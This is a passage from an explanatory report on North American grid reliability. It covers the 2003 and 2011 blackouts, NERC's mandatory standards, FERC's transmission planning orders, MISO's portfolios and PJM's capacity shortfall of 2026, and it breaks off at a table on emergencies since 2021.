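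Power lines expand and sag as they heat up, so utilities have to keep trees well clear of them. FirstEnergy cleared its routes on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, and some trees had grown too tall. Three of its 345-kilovolt lines, the main routes into the Cleveland area, hit trees that afternoon:

| Line | Final trip | Load when it tripped |
|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44 percent of its rating |
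| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88 percent of its rating |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93 percent of its emergency rating |

None of the three lines had exceeded its emergency limit. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and after the first loss the system no longer met the N-1 rule. NERC's policies gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore a secure state, but its operators did not know they had lost a line.

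Outside callers repeatedly told FirstEnergy's operators about signs of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called at 14:32 because the Star-South Canton line had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times and warned at 15:46 that the plant might not stay connected much longer. No one in the control room told the computer staff until 15:42 that the screens did not seem to be updating. FirstEnergy's operators worked on two sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely passed on what callers had told them.

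At 15:56 PJM told FirstEnergy by phone that another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, appeared to be over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this, and its staff thought that AEP had lost some equipment. FirstEnergy also used a higher limit for the line, 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to megawatts), while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076.

Meanwhile, power that the large lines could no longer carry had moved onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines. Sixteen of these failed, starting at 15:39, and customers using about 600 megawatts in and around Akron lost power. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star also tripped, although it had not touched anything. Its protective relay had responded to a combination of low voltage and high current, which a short circuit also produces.

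The Task Force treats this as the last moment when anyone could have prevented the wider blackout. Its modelling indicates that disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before then would have been enough. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout affected. FirstEnergy had no system to disconnect customers automatically when voltage was low, and no one ordered operators to do it manually.

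After Sammis-Star, the failures spread too quickly for dispatchers to act. Relays disconnected lines across Ohio and then Michigan, often because their settings made them react to heavy loading as though it were a distant fault. At about 16:10:38, power bound for Detroit and Cleveland surged the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Within seconds, the lines between PJM and New York tripped, leaving the Northeast cut off with too little generation. It broke into smaller islands, most of which went dark. Most of New England kept its power because generation and demand on its island happened to balance. The dense high-voltage networks of PJM and AEP absorbed the swings. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

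### What MISO could see

MISO was the reliability coordinator for 37 control areas between Manitoba and Kentucky. Unlike PJM, it did not dispatch power plants centrally, so it depended on utilities like FirstEnergy to change the output of plants or cut off customers. It was mainly supposed to contribute a wider view of the grid than any single utility had.

MISO lost much of its view of the grid at about 12:15, when its state estimator stopped giving usable results because the model still showed a failed Indiana line in service. An analyst turned off the automatic five-minute runs, corrected the model, got a good solution at 13:00, and went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. When they restarted the program, it failed again because the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02. The line was in PJM's area, and MISO's estimator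 had no live link to it. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said the line was in service. MISO called PJM to check at about 15:30 and had the software fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

The outage of the Stuart-Atlanta transmission line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It contributed to the blackout only because missing information about the line disabled the software that could have revealed the danger elsewhere.

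MISO also had a simpler program that monitored selected groups of lines. It got its outage data from a shared NERC database, which some companies updated only once a day. NERC concluded that with current data, the program would have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload another line, giving MISO and FirstEnergy 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper failed. Instead, MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36 to warn about the possible loss of Hanna-Juniper, which had already failed. MISO's computers had also received signals that circuit breakers on the Harding-Chamberlin line had opened, but its staff had to look up which line a breaker belonged to. They discovered the outage only when they read the log that evening.

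PJM and AEP saw part of the problem from the other side of the border. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to reduce the load on the Star-South Canton line by cutting 350 megawatts of scheduled trades. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators stopped to check why this one was so large, and the line failed while they were discussing it. The cut would have done little good because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers, and FirstEnergy needed to disconnect some of them. PJM and MISO had no agreed procedure for responding when one saw a violation in the other's area.

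MISO's legal position was also weak, because FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners and did not take service under its tariff. The Task Force found that MISO therefore lacked the authority that NERC's policy required a coordinator to have, but that it should have issued directives to FirstEnergy anyway. Clearer authority alone would probably not have prevented the blackout, since MISO's staff did not know how much danger the grid was in. FERC had foreseen some of the difficulty and, before approving MISO, asked NERC whether the arrangements with PJM could keep the grid reliable. NERC provisionally said yes.

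### Who was responsible

The investigators' interim report of November 2003 listed six violations of NERC's policies. The final report dropped two of them and added three, which left seven:

| Organisation | Violation |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing Harding-Chamberlin |
| FirstEnergy | Did not tell neighbouring systems about the emergency |
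| FirstEnergy | Did not use its state estimator and contingency analysis to assess the system |
| FirstEnergy | Had monitoring equipment that did not alert operators to important changes |
| MISO | Did not notify other coordinators of potential problems |
| MISO | Used data that were not live to support real-time operations |
| MISO and PJM | Had no procedure for a violation that one of them saw in the other's area |

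In July 2004, NERC instead looked for causes that were each necessary for the blackout and together sufficient, and found nine. Five concerned FirstEnergy's failure to notice what was happening, and one concerned trees near its lines. The other three were gaps in data and procedure at the coordinators. By this reasoning, either a competent utility or a competent coordinator could have prevented the blackout.

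The 2003 blackout is poor evidence that separation makes grids unsafe. The fault began inside FirstEnergy, a utility that still ran its own grid, with its own control room, computer staff and tree crews. The investigators ruled out heavy regional power flows and weak voltage support from independent power plants as direct causes, although several people had told the Task Force that competition was to blame because traders were sending power farther than the lines were designed to carry it. They concluded that if companies had followed the existing rules, the disturbance would either not have grown into a blackout or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. They still asked the US and Canadian governments to commission an independent study of competition and reliability. Blackouts before restructuring had similar causes. NERC compared 2003 with the Northeast blackout of 1965 and the western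 outages of 1996, and found recurring problems such as lines touching trees, poorly trained operators and control rooms where staff could not see what was happening on the grid.

But the investigation found some costs of dividing the industry. When investigators asked control areas what independent plants had been doing that day, the control areas often had no record, and some said the information was commercially confidential. The Task Force wanted contracts that required these plants to provide voltage support on request and paid them for the sales they lost by doing so. An integrated utility would not have needed such contracts with its own plants. The border between MISO and PJM was another weakness. It ran between neighbouring utilities in Ohio and created 18 separate boundaries between control areas that the two coordinators had to manage. In New York, one operator was both the coordinator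 and the only control area, whereas the Midwest had given a new body responsibility for the wider system but left most of the controls with the utilities.

### From peer pressure to federal law

In 2003 NERC could still enforce its policies only through reciprocity and peer pressure. Its members voted on the rules, and the regional councils that paid its $13 million budget got their money from the companies they oversaw. Companies did not have to fix faults that audits found, and confidentiality rules kept NERC from receiving details of which companies had broken which policies. FirstEnergy had lowered its minimum voltage limits around Cleveland in 1999 and disclosed this in a filing to FERC, and NERC found that nobody had challenged the change.

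NERC acted first, using the means it already had. In February 2004 it told FirstEnergy to make sure it could shed 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order from MISO or its own operator. It told MISO to get its software working, provide backups, and check that its agreements gave it authority to direct members in an emergency. It also called for operators everywhere to have five days of emergency training a year. The Task Force endorsed all this and added its own recommendations, 46 in total. The most important was that Congress should make the standards mandatory.

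Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, nearly forty years after legislators first proposed a federal reliability law. The act required FERC to certify a single organisation to write and enforce standards for everyone who owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid, including city-owned utilities and cooperatives, most of which FERC could not otherwise regulate. FERC certified NERC in July 2006. In March 2007, in Order 693, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but asked for changes to most of those 83. The approved standards became binding in June 2007.

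NERC thus became a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under government supervision. Its money now comes mainly from charges based on electricity use, and FERC approves its budget each year.

### How NERC writes a standard

A standard begins as a request and can take years to become law. For most of the period since 2007 the usual route has been:

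1. Anyone may ask NERC for a new standard or a change to an old one. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem.
2. A committee elected by the industry decides whether to proceed. It appoints a drafting team, made up largely of engineers and compliance staff from companies that will have to obey the rule.
3. The team publishes a draft, normally for 45 days, and responds to comments.
4. Companies, regulators and large customers who have joined the ballot vote near the end of that period. Three-quarters of them must take part, and the draft needs a weighted two-thirds majority. If it fails, the team revises it and holds another vote.
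5. NERC's board adopts the standard. Its trustees must be independent of the companies that NERC regulates.
6. FERC approves the standard or sends it back with reasons. It can't rewrite the text itself.

The weighting prevents the largest group from outvoting everyone else. NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, system operators and large customers. If segment s casts aₛ votes in favour and nₛ against, its weight wₛ is 1, or (aₛ + nₛ)/10 when fewer than ten of its members vote. The draft passes if

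Σₛ wₛ · aₛ/(aₛ + nₛ) ≥ ⅔ · Σₛ wₛ

Suppose only three segments vote. Transmission owners vote 45 to 15 in favor, generators vote 24 to 16 against, and all five system operators vote yes. The segments' weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the weighted yes vote is 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.65 out of a possible 2.5, or 66 percent, and the draft narrowly fails. If one generator switched from no to yes, the result would rise to 67 percent and the draft would pass. The five system operators together have half the weight of the 60 transmission owners, despite being a twelfth as numerous.

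As the Task Force proposed, FERC returns a standard it disapproves of to NERC with an explanation. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, so the engineers who know the equipment keep control of the wording, which is one reason critics call the system industry-led. This arrangement also let the industry keep voting down a standard that FERC had ordered. At FERC's direction, NERC later changed its rules so that its board can bypass the ballot in such a case. The board first did this in August 2024, for a rule requiring wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected through brief disturbances.

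### How NERC enforces it

Regional bodies do most of the checking for NERC. There were eight in 2012 and are now six. They audit coordinators and other major operators about every three years and investigate after blackouts. But companies report many violations themselves, because doing so can reduce the penalty.

When a regional body finds a violation, it assesses the risk to the grid and requires the company to correct the problem. Minor cases may end there, but for serious ones the regional body proposes a penalty, which the company can accept, negotiate or contest at a hearing. NERC reviews the result and files it with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC takes up the case or the company appeals. FERC can also investigate and impose penalties itself.

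The maximum penalty applies to each day a violation lasts, so a long violation can become very expensive. Florida Power & Light, whose customers lost power in a blackout in February 2008, agreed to a $25 million settlement the next year. FirstEnergy paid no such penalty for 2003 because the rules it broke were voluntary. Federal agencies that run transmission lines still cannot be fined, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the law does not permit it.

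### What a coordinator may now order

The new standards removed the uncertainty over MISO's authority. They require utilities to obey a coordinator's instructions, so the coordinator no longer needs a contract with a utility to give it a binding instruction. A company that can't comply, for instance because the order would be unsafe, must tell the coordinator, which can then try something else. Operators who receive a spoken instruction must also repeat it back so the sender can correct any misunderstanding.

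A coordinator's duties are strictest for interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could lead to instability or a cascade (FERC and NERC, 2012). If the system exceeds one of these limits, the coordinator must start corrective action without delay and end the violation within 30 minutes, and it may use every available resource, including load shedding. Other standards dealt with what had gone wrong in Ohio. One requires owners of large lines to inspect their routes every year and keep trees a minimum distance away.

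This authority stops at the edge of a coordinator's area, so MISO and PJM also needed a joint operating agreement, which they reached at the end of December 2003. Under it, they exchange live data and models, tell each other about planned outages, follow common emergency procedures and coordinate some of their planning. Each also agreed to watch specific lines near the border that its own plants affected.

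In April 2005, when MISO began to run a central market, the two operators started adjusting power plants on both sides of the border to relieve these lines. Suppose a line in PJM's area is too full, and PJM would have to spend $80 for each megawatt of relief. PJM sends that figure to MISO every few minutes. If MISO can provide the same relief for $30, it adjusts its own plants first. Each operator is entitled to a share of the line's capacity, based largely on past use. MISO pays PJM for the relief if its flows exceed its share, and PJM pays MISO if they are below it. In 2003, AEP and PJM had tried cutting scheduled trades instead, which usually took 30 to 60 minutes to work and couldn't reduce the power that a utility was sending to its own customers.

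MISO's powers came to resemble PJM's in other ways. In January 2009 it took over balancing from its member utilities and combined their areas into one. The border between the two also moved in June 2011, when FirstEnergy's Ohio lines, which had joined MISO after the blackout, transferred to PJM.

### The Southwest blackout of 2011

The first large test of a coordinator with these legal powers came on 8 September 2011. At 15:27, during work at an Arizona substation, a 500-kilovolt line carrying power towards San Diego tripped. Eleven minutes later, all of San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico's Baja California had no power. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers, or some 7 million people according to KESQ's *Feds cite poor planning for 2011 blackout* (2012).

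Losing one line should not have had this effect. The N-1 rule had been binding for four years, and the same line had tripped two months earlier without starting a cascade. FERC and NERC found that operators were not running the system in a secure N-1 state that afternoon, because planning was poor and they knew too little about conditions outside their own areas.

When the large line failed, its power moved to smaller lines farther north belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, an integrated utility in the California desert. Two of the district's transformers overloaded and shut down within 40 seconds. They could carry 110 percent of their normal rating in an emergency, and the district had set their relays to disconnect them at 127 percent, although NERC's guideline called for at least 150 percent. The narrow margin gave operators almost no time to reduce the load before the transformers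 shut down.

More lines and plants then failed until power could reach San Diego only by the route south from Los Angeles. When that route overloaded, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant cut it, which blacked out San Diego and disconnected both of the plant's reactors. The scheme's owner, Southern California Edison, had classified it as a safety net against unlikely events, and none of the affected companies had studied what it might do to the rest of the grid.

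The reliability coordinator was the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which monitored the entire western grid from two offices. It received data from across the region and could order any of the operators involved to act, but it issued no directives during the 11 minutes.

The coordinator had little time to give an order in 2011. In 2003 an hour passed between the first critical line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, but in 2011 the transformers were lost less than a minute after the line failed. To be useful, an order would have had to come earlier in the day. Plants in San Diego and Baja California were producing about 1,600 megawatts less than their summer peak output, and FERC and NERC concluded that operators could have started more local generation beforehand if they had predicted the effect of losing the line. The remedy in Ohio would have been an emergency order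 to cut off customers, while around San Diego it would have been an ordinary dispatch instruction, provided someone knew it was needed.

WECC and the local operators did not know this partly because of how they had classified the equipment. The Imperial Irrigation District's network ran at 92 kilovolts, below the usual 100-kilovolt threshold for NERC's standards. Operators therefore left it out of many studies and did not monitor it closely, even though it ran in parallel with the big line and would pick up its power if that line failed. Earlier studies had pointed to the network's importance. Operators in the West had also not put any of their limits in the class that triggers the coordinator's strict 30-minute duty. FERC and NERC told WECC to consider whether the failed line and the route south from Los Angeles should have such limits.

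They also listed inadequate planning and awareness as causes of both blackouts, problems that mandatory standards had not fixed. Investigators had better evidence in 2011. After the 2003 blackout they had spent months reconciling records from clocks that disagreed, but in 2011 synchronised sensors across the West supplied 30 readings a second. However, the West had installed those sensors through a voluntary programme, and operators had not used them to prevent the cascade.

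Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman, said the findings showed a growing need for coordination in the West, where 37 balancing authorities and 53 transmission operators shared one grid. The inquiry produced 27 recommendations, and NERC's chief executive wrote to WECC in July 2012 about eight broader problems, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. This time there were penalties. The Imperial Irrigation District settled for $12 million in 2014, and WECC settled for $16 million in 2015 over its work as coordinator. Each could spend most of the money to improve reliability.

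WECC had also enforced NERC's standards in the West, although it kept enforcement and coordination in separate parts of the organisation. In 2014 it transferred the coordinator's job to a new independent company, Peak Reliability. Peak closed at the end of 2019, after California's system operator and others decided to provide the service themselves. Several coordinators now divide the western grid, and they have to exchange the data and models that one organisation used to hold.

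## Can a system operator plan the grid when other firms decide what to build?

An integrated utility planned its power plants and transmission lines together. Suppose a city needed another 500 megawatts. A gas plant on its outskirts would cost $70 million a year. A plant farther west would cost $45 million a year but need a new line costing another $15 million a year. The utility would build the western plant and the line, for a total of $60 million a year. If state regulators accepted such a plan, customers repaid the investment, plus a profit for the company, over several decades.

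After separation, no single company can choose the $60 million plan. Investors won't commit to the western plant until they know the line will be built, and the company that would own the line can't justify it to regulators until someone has committed to the plant. The plant near the city needs no line, so it may get built even though it costs more. A system operator can reach the same answer as the old utility, but it has to get one company to build the line and hope that another builds the plant.

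### From forecast to bill

A regional plan starts with a forecast of demand. PJM makes its own forecast and adds the large new customers, mainly data centres, that local utilities tell it to expect. Early in 2026 it expected its summer peak demand to grow by about 82,000 megawatts over 15 years, to 239,000, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

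Planners then model the grid as they expect it to look several years ahead and simulate the failures listed in NERC's standards. This is like the contingency analysis that dispatchers run all day, but with some harsher tests, such as the loss of a second line before operators have recovered from the loss of the first. If a line overloads in the model, the plan has to include a remedy. In other studies, planners look for lines that would pay for themselves by relieving congestion.

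The third step is to select projects. For many problems, PJM invites both utilities and independent developers to propose solutions, though it gives urgent or minor work directly to the local utility. PJM's engineers compare the costs and check that each proposal doesn't just move the overload somewhere else. Its board then approves the winners.

Finally, PJM divides the cost. For its largest lines, it spreads half over the whole region in proportion to demand and charges the other half to the zones whose customers use the line most in its model. Suppose a line costs $400 million, and one zone has 10 percent of the region's demand but 60 percent of the modelled use. That zone's customers pay $20 million of the first half and $120 million of the second. Utilities and states fight over these formulas for years, since a zone that can show it hardly benefits from a line pays much less.

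Transmission owners in PJM have agreed to build the lines the plan assigns them if they can get permits and recover their costs. State agencies grant most of those permits, and PJM can't overrule a refusal. The terms of the duty to build are also in dispute. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Doubts FERC Overstepped On PJM Project Rules*, a federal appeals court is deciding whether FERC can make utilities sign a standard agreement for projects that a regional operator assigned to them directly.

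### Orders 890, 1000 and 1920

Order 888 gave other companies access to utilities' transmission lines but left each utility to plan its own network, largely in private. In February 2007, FERC's Order 890 required utilities to share their planning data and assumptions, treat other companies' needs like their own, and coordinate with their neighbours.

Order 1000, from July 2011, required each region to produce a plan and to settle in advance how it would share the cost of regional lines. It also removed the federal "right of first refusal", which had let an existing utility claim any such line in its territory before a competitor could bid. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014. But removing the right gave utilities a reason to prefer local lines that they planned alone and charged to their own customers, because those lines still faced no competition. Several states also passed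 laws that restored the right.

By 2024 FERC had concluded that regional planning was not working well enough. According to Harvard EELP's *Regional Transmission Planning Rule*, FERC found that utilities had developed most new lines through their own uncoordinated processes or because a plant developer had asked to connect, and that customers were paying more than necessary.

FERC's remedy, Order 1920 of May 2024, requires planners to look at least 20 years ahead, under at least three plausible scenarios, and to count seven kinds of benefit. Planners had often judged a line on one benefit at a time. A $100 million line that would save $70 million in fuel and avoid $50 million of other grid repairs fails on either benefit alone but passes when planners add the two. Planners must now evaluate such lines, but they don't have to select any.

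FERC's commissioners approved the order by two votes to one. The dissenter, Mark Christie, objected that the order diminished the states' role in planning, according to Crowell's *Order No. 1920*. FERC strengthened that role in November 2024 and dealt with further objections in *Building for the Future Through Electric Regional Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation* (2025), known as Order 1920-B.

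The order remains in force while the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considers the challenges to it. Some challengers want the judges to strike it down or narrow it, and others argue that it doesn't go far enough. The court heard arguments on 15 September 2026 and had not ruled by early November. Most regions have told FERC how they intend to comply, but FERC has not yet decided on those filings.

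Not all state governments share Christie's objection. A group of states led by Massachusetts filed a brief on FERC's side (Amici Curiae States, 2026). The Organization of PJM States (2026), which represents the region's utility regulators, also supports the order and argues that PJM helps states by countering the monopoly power of the utilities that own the lines.

### MISO's portfolios

MISO has planned transmission lines for wind farms that didn't exist yet. The best wind in its region blows across Iowa, Minnesota and the Dakotas, far from the largest cities. Developers couldn't finance wind farms without lines, but many states had passed laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power, so MISO could be fairly sure the wind farms would be built. In December 2011 it approved 17 "multi-value" transmission projects and charged their cost to customers across the region according to how much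 electricity they used. Michigan objected that it would pay for wind power that its own renewable energy law didn't count. A federal appeals court largely upheld the charge in 2013.

MISO approved two more groups of lines under its long-range plan. The last column gives MISO's own estimates of benefits per dollar of cost.

| Portfolio | Approved | Projects | Estimated cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
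| Multi-value | December 2011 | 17 | $5.2 billion | $1.80 to $3.00 |
| Long-range, tranche 1 | July 2022 | 18 | $10.3 billion | At least $2.60 |
| Long-range, tranche 2.1 | December 2024 | 24 | $21.8 billion | $1.80 to $3.50 |

The first portfolio is the best evidence that an operator can plan lines ahead of plants it doesn't control. Wind capacity in MISO roughly tripled over the next dozen years, although federal tax credits and cheaper turbines helped. In 2017, with many of the lines built, MISO raised its estimate of the benefits to between $2.20 and $3.40 per dollar spent. These figures come from models that compare the real grid with a hypothetical one, and MISO had an interest in the result. The last of the 17 projects, a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin, did not enter service until September 2024, after years of lawsuits over its route through a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi.

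The newest portfolio is more contentious. MISO's independent market monitor argued that planners had assumed an unrealistic mix of future power plants and so overstated the benefits. In July 2025 regulators in five states asked FERC to stop MISO from spreading the cost across the region.

### Lines between regions

Planning across operators' borders has produced far less. Order 1000 required neighbouring regions to exchange data and agree on how to share the cost of lines that served both, but it didn't require a joint plan. A line between MISO and PJM had to do well in a joint study and then be selected for each operator's own plan, and the two operators measured benefits differently. In 2017 they agreed on five small upgrades costing about $20 million in total, less than 0.5% of the cost of MISO's 2011 portfolio. By 2024 no two regions had used the Order 1000 process to plan a major new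 line between them.

That November, NERC finished a study that Congress had ordered and recommended adding 35,000 megawatts of transfer capability between neighbouring regions. Order 1920 did little to close this gap, because the long-term plans it requires each cover only one region.

MISO and the Southwest Power Pool made more progress by working outside Order 1000. They planned five lines near their shared border that will cost roughly $1.7 billion, and new plants that connect there will pay for most of it. Private developers can also build a "merchant" line at their own risk, but they need customers to pay for it. One of these developers, Invenergy, has asked FERC to let such lines earn capacity payments in MISO (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*).

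### How much generation is enough

Resource adequacy means having enough capacity to meet demand at nearly all times. The usual American standard allows a shortage on one day in ten years. If C is the capacity available on day d and D is that day's highest demand, planners need

Σ_d P(C_d < D_d) ≤ 0.1

where the sum runs over the days of one year. They estimate the probabilities by simulating many years of weather and breakdowns. If capacity falls short on 250 days in 1,000 simulated years, the result is 0.25, and they add capacity to the model until it drops to 0.1. They then express the answer as a reserve margin over expected peak demand. For the year starting in June 2028, PJM needs 20 percent.

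Someone then has to pay for the capacity. California's regulators require most retailers to contract for enough of it, while Texas has no such requirement and relies mainly on high prices during shortages. In PJM, a utility can show that it has arranged its own supply, but most capacity is sold in an annual auction, normally held three years before it is needed. PJM draws up a demand curve, owners submit offers, and all winners receive the same price, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains. FERC has approved a cap and a floor on that price.

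The auction counts only the output that PJM expects from a plant when the system is most at risk. The new gas plant that PJM uses as a benchmark gets credit for about 79 percent of its full output, and solar plants get much less. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt-day, each credited megawatt earns its owner about $119,000 a year on top of what the plant makes from selling electricity.

### The connection queue

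A developer that wants to connect a new plant applies to the system operator, which studies how the plant would affect the surrounding grid. Under "but for" cost allocation, as FERC defines it, the developer pays for any upgrade that the regional plan wouldn't have included without the plant. Until July 2023, PJM studied applications one by one, in the order they arrived.

That order could stop projects that were viable together. Suppose three developers want to connect in the same area, where the lines are full. A $60 million upgrade would make room for all of them, and each could pay $25 million toward it. PJM bills the first developer for the whole $60 million, so it withdraws. The second then gets the same bill and withdraws, and so does the third. None of the plants gets built, although the developers could together have paid $75 million.

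PJM now studies applications in groups and gives priority to projects that are ready to build. In the example, the three developers would each pay $20 million. If one withdrew, the other two would owe $30 million each and would probably withdraw too. Operators therefore require deposits and evidence that developers control their sites. FERC ordered similar changes across the country in 2023, and an appeals court upheld them in July 2026 (Farah and Camacho, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds FERC rule to speed up clean energy grid connections*).

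People disagree about whether the queue keeps plants off the grid. Developers often blame it, and some of PJM's evidence supports them. A plant that could open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, so the old process was still limiting supply when data-centre demand began rising quickly. Costs can also change late in the process. Utility Dive reported that FERC rejected a complaint from RWE, which wanted to connect a 125-megawatt solar and battery project in Maryland. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, nevertheless said the developer had paid for several rounds of studies "only to discover significant unexpected network upgrade costs."

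PJM says its reforms have worked and the main obstacles now lie elsewhere. About 57,000 megawatts of projects have finished its studies and either signed or been offered a connection agreement. But since 2020, developers have cancelled signed agreements for about 24,000 megawatts, more than half of it gas. In its report, PJM blames local opposition and a shortage of equipment, and says waits for turbines and large transformers have grown from 18 months to three or four years.

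PJM was defending its own record, so its figures need careful reading. A solar plant earns credit for only a small part of its full output, so the 57,000 megawatts would add much less than that to reserves. Some of the cancelled projects may also have failed because their budgets became outdated during years in the queue. Even so, a faster queue would not get a project the turbines or building permits it needs.

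A third view is that the queue results from planning lines and plants separately. The Southwest Power Pool has designed a "Consolidated Planning Process" to plan them together, which two FERC commissioners praised as "outside-the-box thinking". PJM has proposed its own overhaul, which covers new customers as well as new plants. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association objects that PJM's proposal would slow both down (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*).

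### PJM's shortfall in 2026

PJM had spare capacity for years. Between 2011 and 2023 owners closed about 54,000 megawatts of plants, mostly old ones, and new gas plants replaced many of them while demand stayed flat. Then forecasts of demand from data centres rose sharply. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of each auction:

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Target reserve margin | Margin obtained |
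|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 15.5% | 23.3% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, fell 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement. The previous auction fell short by 6,517 megawatts, and PJM (2026) said that its region as a whole had never fallen short before these two. PJM will therefore have thinner reserves and a greater risk of blackouts than the one-in-ten standard allows, though blackouts aren't certain.

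The price had risen elevenfold in four auctions, but the July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. This was partly because a new plant now takes about 44 months to develop, and PJM held the auction only 23 months before the supply year, after delays ordered by FERC had disrupted its schedule. PJM also blames the price cap, which it says can discourage investment and send capacity to neighbouring regions. The cap's direct effect was small, however. Even if PJM had accepted every offer, including the 1,300 or so megawatts it didn't buy, it would have fallen more than 5,000 megawatts short.

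PJM's rules call for a "backstop" auction after three consecutive auctions with large shortfalls. In January 2026, its board decided to hold one without waiting for the third shortfall. Under the plan, PJM would contract for new supply for up to 15 years and charge the cost to the retailers and utilities that serve large new customers. It planned to accept offers from 30 September to 21 October.

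On 29 September, FERC accepted PJM's plan but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*. FERC wanted to examine who would pay, what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM, and how much collateral electricity retailers would have to post. It also encouraged PJM to save time by filing a better version. PJM put off the auction. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reported that the chair, Swett, was irritated.

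PJM filed the new version on 29 October. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), offers would open on 1 March 2027 and results would follow on 10 May. PJM would pay up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day, 71 percent more than the July price. Buying the full 6,831 megawatts at that rate would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

PJM may need far less capacity than the gap of about 6,800 megawatts it still cited in October. It will recalculate the gap and set the final target on 28 April. In early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the analysts are right, PJM could have bought roughly ten times as much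 capacity in the September auction as it needed for 2028/29, under contracts lasting up to 15 years.

Exelon, which owns several local utilities in the region, has instead asked FERC to make PJM hold a "prompt" capacity auction, shortly before the supply year rather than three years ahead. PJM would then have a much better forecast, but a developer that waited for the result would have no time to build anything.

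### Plans for lines and plans for plants

An operator can carry out a plan for transmission lines almost as an integrated utility would, though more slowly. MISO could do so in 2011 because it had a cost-sharing rule in place before it chose the projects, utilities were ready to build them, and a tariff recovered the money from customers. Planning between regions has usually stalled because neighbouring operators have no common plan and no strong rule for dividing the cost.

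For power plants, the operator can publish a forecast and offer a price. PJM's auction sets that price one year at a time, while a plant takes decades to pay for itself. The 15-year backstop contracts are closer to what the old utility could promise its investors, and to the long-term contracts that Joskow thought a separated industry would need, but they still depend on someone accepting the offer.

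Owners also decide when to close plants, but the federal government has intervened. In August 2026, the Department of Energy ordered PJM to keep two units at Pennsylvania's Eddystone power station available until 20 November (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Weeks later, an appeals court threw out a similar order for a coal plant in Michigan. According to Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026), the judges said the department's idea of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute".

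Georgia Power, an integrated utility, can still plan power plants and transmission lines together. In December 2025 Georgia's regulators approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for the company, largely to serve data centres. If the data centres don't arrive, other customers may have to pay for plants they don't need. They have already paid for the decision to build the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear station, which cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion and opened about seven years late. In PJM, by contrast, a developer's own investors bear most of the loss when it abandons a project.

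## How have system operators performed in the worst emergencies since 2021?

A system operator has to handle an emergency with the plants, fuel and lines that other companies have provided. Operators did this during the Texas freeze of February 2021, Winter Storm Elliott in the eastern US in December 2022, and the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Another winter storm in January 2026 tested whether the industry had learned from the 2021 and 2022 storms.

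| Event | Generation lost | Most load cut at once | Duration of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | 34,000 MW on average for over two days | 20,000 MW | Nearly three days |
| Southwest Power Pool, February 2021 | 20,000 MW on average for over four days | 2,718 MW | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, December 2022 | More than 6,000 MW | About 3,000 MW | About 8 hours over two days |
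| Duke Energy in the Carolinas, December 2022 | More than 1,000 MW overnight | About 2,000 MW | Up to about 4 hours |
| PJM, December 2022 | About 46,000 MW | None | None |
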